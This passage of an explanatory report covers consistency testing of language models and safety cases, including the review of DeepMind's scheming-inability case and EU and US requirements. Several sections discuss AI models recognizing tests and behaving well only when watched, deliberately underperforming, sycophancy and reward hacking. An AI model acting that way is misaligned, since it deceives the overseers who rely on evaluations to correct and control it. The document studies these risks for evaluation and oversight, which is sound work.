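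Correcting with negation greatly improved the forecaster's results on the negation check but made it less accurate and far less consistent about pairs of events. A developer who tested only negation would have wrongly concluded that the forecaster had improved overall. Correcting with expected evidence improved the Brier score and the results on most of the other checks, perhaps because each round brings in a new related question. Negation failures became more common, but the average negation violation became smaller. Paleka and colleagues don't consider the overall gains reliable, and the experiment used one small model.

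Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still argue that developers should train models for consistency. They point out that some faults are invisible in single answers. A model that agrees with whatever view a user expresses may sound reasonable in each conversation, and the problem appears only when someone compares its answers to users with opposite views. It is also usually easier to recognize that two answers conflict than to write a correct answer. Their proposed objective is

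L + λ × E[φ],

where L is the usual training objective, φ is 0 for consistent answers and −1 for inconsistent ones, E is the average over sets of related inputs, and λ determines how much consistency counts.

They keep L in the formula because a model trained only for consistency might learn to give vague, overcautious answers that never conflict. They also hope that training on some relations will carry over to others, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones. That is possible, but they don't test it, and the negation results suggest it may not happen.

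Training for consistency can also reinforce misbehavior. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained open models to misbehave in various ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Most rewarded agreement between a model's own answers and didn't use logical rules. The training usually reduced reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored. But sycophancy, or agreeing with users' mistakes, fell in only 25% of 174 runs. The sycophantic models confirmed wrong answers to arithmetic problems so reliably that training on their own outputs reinforced the behavior.

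This effect depends heavily on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in Llama base models but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. The researchers had also planted the faults themselves. Even so, the experiment supports fixing stable faults before training for consistency, as a precaution, because a consistency check may no longer find them afterwards.

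An optimizer can make this kind of training safer. Paleka and colleagues suggest training the model against an adversary that keeps creating checks the model is likely to fail, so the model can't just learn to pass a fixed list. Developers would still need separate checks, and preferably a separate search method, to tell whether the model had improved or had only learned to beat that adversary.

### Models that recognize a test

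A model might also avoid contradictions only when it recognizes a test. Pres and colleagues worry that extensive consistency training could encourage a model to form a stable picture of itself, which would help it detect evaluations. It could then behave well during evaluations and pursue other aims elsewhere. But they argue that this deception should become harder to sustain as the checks cover more situations. Fluri and colleagues likewise hope to use consistency checks to detect lies, assuming that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth.

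That reply works for lies told during the test, but not for a model that answers honestly throughout the test and lies only afterwards, because during the test it has no false story to keep consistent.

Models can recognize tests, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all of OpenAI's conventional ones. But there seems to be no published measurement of whether models contradict themselves less when they recognize a test. A tester could look for this by asking the same questions in the style of a benchmark and in the style of a user, then comparing the failure rates. A higher rate in the user style wouldn't prove that recognition was the cause, since the remarks about coffee and phone batteries increased inconsistency without any sign that the model had recognized a test before they were added. It would be better to keep the style fixed and compare runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with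 runs in which it doesn't.

If models do behave more carefully on obvious tests, an optimizer has an advantage over a fixed benchmark. Questions that look like real use would get higher violation scores, so the search would favour them. That can happen only if some of its starting questions are realistic enough to be mistaken for real use, which is a good reason to start from real users' questions.

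## What a safety case can claim from these tests

A company that tests a model has to decide whether the results justify using it. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use safety cases to make similar decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

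*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model contradicts itself less than once in 100,000 pairs". Evidence is a record that readers can trust, such as a test log. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might fail. For example, the log may be incomplete, which weakens the evidence, or the test questions may have been easier than real ones, which weakens the argument.

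Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A safety case that went straight from "the search found nothing" to "the model is consistent" would have the same gap.

### A fragment for a forecasting model

Suppose an aid agency uses a model as a forecaster. Its planning software asks for the probability of an event, such as a flood in a certain district, and then asks for the probability of the opposite in a separate call. The agency would like to make this claim:

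*Over the next six months, with the current model and settings, the two probabilities will add up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8 in fewer than one pair in 100,000.*

The claim names a severity, a rate, a use and a period. It doesn't cover other checks, such as paraphrases, and it doesn't promise that the forecasts are accurate. The agency divides it into four smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
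|---|---|---|
| Violations are rare among past pairs | 400,000 pairs drawn at random from the agency's logs, with no violations | Pairs from the same planning report resemble one another |
| The test notices violations | Known contradictions that testers insert into the transcripts | The script misreads some of the model's answers |
| No narrow kind of question fails every time | Three search campaigns that found nothing, using a search that found 29 of 29 planted faults | Natural faults are harder to find than planted ones |
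| Future pairs resemble past ones | A comparison of older and newer logs | A new crisis changes the questions, or the supplier updates the model |

By the rule of three, 400,000 clean pairs put the failure rate below 7.5 in a million, which is better than the agency needs. But each defeater that turns out to be true raises that limit. Suppose the pairs came in groups of ten from the same report, with a correlation of 0.1 between results, and the script caught only 80% of the contradictions that testers inserted. Suppose also that some kinds of question could become up to three times as common as they were in the logs. The limit then rises as follows:

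| Adjustment | Upper limit per million pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| Divide the number of pairs by 1.9 for the correlation | 14 |
| Divide the limit by 0.8 for missed contradictions | 18 |
| Multiply by 3 for changes in the questions | 53 |

The last adjustment works because a violation that becomes at most three times as common can add at most three times as much to the failure rate. The adjustment fails if users start asking questions that had no chance of appearing in the test. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking test inputs to real ones, a clean test puts no limit on failures in use, because the model might fail only on questions that are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all real use.

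Test prompts can differ greatly from what users ask. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is partly deliberate, because the test prompts imitate attackers. But finding no failures on them is therefore only weak evidence about how a model behaves with ordinary users.

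At 53 violations per million, the agency can't claim a rate as low as one in 100,000. It can either claim one in 15,000, which leaves a small margin, or test about 2.1 million pairs to support the original claim. At the prices Potash paid for GPT-6.1 Sol, those 4.3 million calls would cost around $11,000. The 95% confidence level still accounts only for random sampling error. The correlation, the 80% and the factor of three are estimates with their own errors, and the safety case should include the source of each.

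The search campaigns don't lower any of these numbers, but they can find faults that the average rate hides. Suppose the model contradicts itself on every question about one small district, and those questions make up five pairs in a million. The random test has about one chance in seven of missing them all, and the average rate would be low enough to meet even the original claim. For planners in that district, however, the failure rate is 100%. If a search reliably finds planted faults of this kind but finds none in the model itself, such a fault is less likely.

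### From a rate to a number of contradictions

A low rate can still produce many failures when a model has many users. A limit of 7.5 in a million, the same as for Leela's mirrored positions, allows up to 7,500 violations on average in a billion uses. To limit the average to ten, the company would need to show a rate no higher than one in 100 million, which would take about 300 million test sets without a violation.

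Under the same limit, a user whose software asks for 20 pairs a day would have at most about a 5% chance of meeting a violation in a year. A regulator responsible for everyone will care more about the 7,500, so a safety case should give the expected volume next to the rate.

The safety case also needs an estimate of how often a violation leads to a serious mistake. If one in 1,000 does, 7,500 violations produce seven or eight serious mistakes. If planners check every surprising forecast before acting, there may be none. This estimate usually comes from studying how people use the model's answers, since searching the model can't provide it.

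A safety case also has to use the same unit for testing and for use. These tests measure failures per pair of questions, so their failure rate can't be applied directly to a billion single questions. Someone who asks only one question from a pair never sees the contradiction, but may still get the wrong one of the two answers.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. According to the safety case, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and tests on substitute tasks suggest that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

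*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and for being unusually open about the argument's weak points.

The reviewers found no assessment of how confident readers should be in the main claim of Google DeepMind's safety case. The claim's wording also varied, from "almost certainly incapable" in the abstract to "could not" in the diagram of the argument. Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters and still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that the company accepted the remaining risks, but the company hadn't estimated those risks or explained why they were acceptable. It also hadn't set a numerical target for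 risk, so nobody could work out how much evidence would be enough.

The case didn't define "severe harm" either. The reviewers used their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. Without those details, a reader can't convert a failure rate into an expected number of failures.

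The tests were judged to give moderate support to the claim that Gemini does poorly on these particular tasks, but only weak support to the broader claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in use. One reason for the weak support is that the company hadn't ruled out that Gemini was underperforming deliberately.

More testing wouldn't fix every problem. The reviewers point to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The failure was an accident, but it required only the ability to push an update through ordinary controls, which weakens the premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. If that premise is wrong, showing that Gemini lacks stealth doesn't show that it is safe, however many stealth tests it fails.

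The review has limits too. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether Google had used it for that or published it as research. They had little contact with Google, which may have done some of the missing analysis internally. They also gave no confidence figure themselves, because they considered numerical estimates too subjective and saw little value in rating confidence before resolving the defeaters.

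The aid agency's fragment avoids some of these gaps because its claim is much narrower. Testers can count contradictions and calculate a rate, but no comparable count exists for harm from scheming. A safety case about that harm will therefore depend much more on the quality of its argument.

### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent may consult a model thousands of times during one task, so a small failure rate per call can become a large risk per task. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 judgments, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a contradiction, and the contradictions are independent. The risk depends on how many contradictions it takes to cause harm:

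| What causes harm | Chance per task |
|---|---|
| Any one contradiction | 9.5% |
| Any two contradictions | 0.47% |
| Two contradictions in a row | 0.001% |

The failure rate per judgment is the same in every row, so making the agent start again after a suspicious answer may reduce the risk far more than halving the rate of contradictions.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work this out for dangerous tasks, where "success" for the agent is the outcome that testers fear. The agent has to pass several milestones in order. If p is the chance of passing a milestone on one attempt, k is the number of milestones and B is the number of attempts, the chance of finishing a task is roughly

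Bpᵏ

when each failure sends the agent back to the start, and

(Bp)ᵏ/k!

when it keeps its progress. Both formulas hold only while the result is small.

The new analysis used exact versions to calculate its limits for the record of 40 failed attempts, in which an early Gemini model failed ten times at each of four milestones. The original study had reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single complete trial. A user might let the agent keep trying, so the new analysis examines how many attempts the record can cover.

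1. At 97.5% confidence, the highest equal chance per milestone that fits the record solves (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 8.8%.
2. Passing four milestones in a row then has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about six in 100,000.
3. If every failure erases all progress, a successful run of four can begin at any of B − 3 points. The total risk stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation by computer extends this to 185.
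4. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes at any time. The risk passes 1% at the eleventh attempt.

A clean test record can therefore bound the risk of a long task only if testers also model how much progress each failure erases. This assumption matters more as the number of attempts grows. To bound the risk at one in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, testers would need about 1,200 clean results if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they don't.

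Current agents save files, keep notes and resume interrupted work, so a developer should assume that they keep progress unless the design prevents it. The calculations also assume that agents can't skip milestones or find another route, and that continuing from a prepared milestone is no harder than continuing from one reached naturally. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates built from milestones could understate how often agents completed the whole task, and therefore understate the risk.

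### Are clean tests enough to justify release?

Kaur argues that finding no failures in tests can justify a release when failures would be common enough for a test to detect. The amount of evidence required should depend on how harmful a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, release is the better choice only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L.

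For example, a regulator might start with even odds that a model is unsafe and consider an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay. To justify release, the test must then cut those odds a hundredfold. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts with no failures. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. A company can work out these numbers before testing and choose its claim accordingly.

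A safety case can also limit the release to what the evidence covers. With an upper limit of 53 violations in a million pairs, the aid agency could allow about 187,000 pairs and expect at most ten violations. It could then review the results and allow more. This is the best argument for relying on tests, because a limited release provides evidence from real use while keeping the possible damage small.

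Safety engineers object that other industries would never accept testing alone. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout design and development, and that testing them by firing birds at the blades is one step in that process. They criticize AI safety cases for treating a model as safe because its developer couldn't find a problem just before release. Barrett and colleagues also argue that behavioural tests alone can't justify a very high-stakes decision.

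Kaur accepts much of this for rare failures, since developers can't practically run enough clean prompts to learn much about them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how rare and how severe a failure must be before tests are no longer enough. A large random test and a good search seem sufficient for a forecaster whose contradictions waste ten minutes of a planner's time. If a single error by a judge could kill people, the developer also needs another kind of evidence.

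Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, might give researchers a reason to expect consistency even on questions that nobody has tested. They would have such a reason if they could show that a model derives its answers to a question and its negation from the same internal estimate. But researchers can't yet explain large models in that much detail, and Kaur notes that nobody has worked out how much such a finding should shift the odds.

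Formal proof is practical for the software around a model. For example, if a program calculates the probability that an event won't happen by subtracting the model's estimate that it will from 1, engineers can prove that the code is correct. But the proof covers only the arithmetic, so if the model's estimate is wrong, both probabilities will be wrong even though they add up to 1.

### Live consistency checks

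A developer can also keep checking after release. When a user asks for a forecast, the system queries the model in a separate call for the probability of the opposite event. If the two answers conflict by more than a set amount, the system withholds the forecast, queries the model again or sends the question to a person. This check can stop most of the contradictions it covers from reaching users, even if the developer can't prove that contradictions never occur.

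Similar tools already exist for narrower jobs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* describes CHIME, which rewords questions about software bug reports, compares ChatGPT's answers and tries to repair those that disagree. SQLHD checks database queries that a language model has written, comparing the results of related requests to catch errors such as references to tables that don't exist.

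Checking for contradictions takes extra calls, at least twice as many for a negation check. False alarms may be a bigger problem, because badly written negations can outnumber real contradictions by a hundred to one when contradictions are rare. Staff who see that many false alarms will soon stop looking closely, and Barrett and colleagues list this fatigue as a known weakness of human oversight. A fixed question template helps more here than a more sophisticated check because it makes the negation reliable.

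Like any consistency check, a live check misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Users who keep rewording a question until an answer passes will get more of these wrong answers than ordinary users do.

As evidence, however, a live check has an advantage over any test before release, because it uses the questions people actually ask. If ten million independent live pairs produced no violations, the rule of three would put the rate in that period below 0.3 in a million, and the agency would not have to assume that test questions resemble real ones. It would still have to assume that next month's questions will be similar. A rise in alerts would suggest that this assumption, or the safety case as a whole, no longer holds.

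### What regulators and laboratories ask for

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, applies to providers of the most advanced models. It concerns large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so contradictions matter under it only where they contribute to such a risk. A company that follows the code and finds nothing in its tests still has to do the following:

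- estimate the probability and severity of harm
- leave a safety margin, partly because tests may not have brought out everything the model can do
- explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and which foreseeable conditions would make that explanation invalid
- report all relevant test results and how it ran the tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- use methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming.

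The code also calls for giving test teams access to activations and gradients where appropriate. With that access, they could run the white-box searches that outsiders usually can't. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

These rules would have exposed several of the gaps in the DeepMind case, but they leave companies a lot of freedom. For example, companies can give their estimate of risk as a number or just a word such as "moderate". GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make companies' biological-risk tests hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that companies don't have to disclose their decisions about what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing.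 Readers need to know the stopping rule to judge a search that found nothing.

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

American commitments are voluntary and less specific. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

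Laboratories have their own rules for interpreting negative results. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. According to Barrett and colleagues, if a Google model stays below the alert threshold for a dangerous ability, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the level it considers critical. This assumption is sound only if the alert threshold is far enough below the critical level, since developers are trying to make each new model more capable.

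Published reports still leave out much of what readers need. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation between trials. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that the machine-learning conference set disclosure standards for safety claims, including claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

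Kaur's proposed reporting form would cover most of the aid agency's fragment. On it, the company would report what counts as one trial, how many trials there were, how often the search succeeds on a model with a known fault and on an acceptable one, and which claim the results support. If a failure may be too rare for any practical test to find, the company would have to state that clean results can't rule it out and name the other evidence it relies on.
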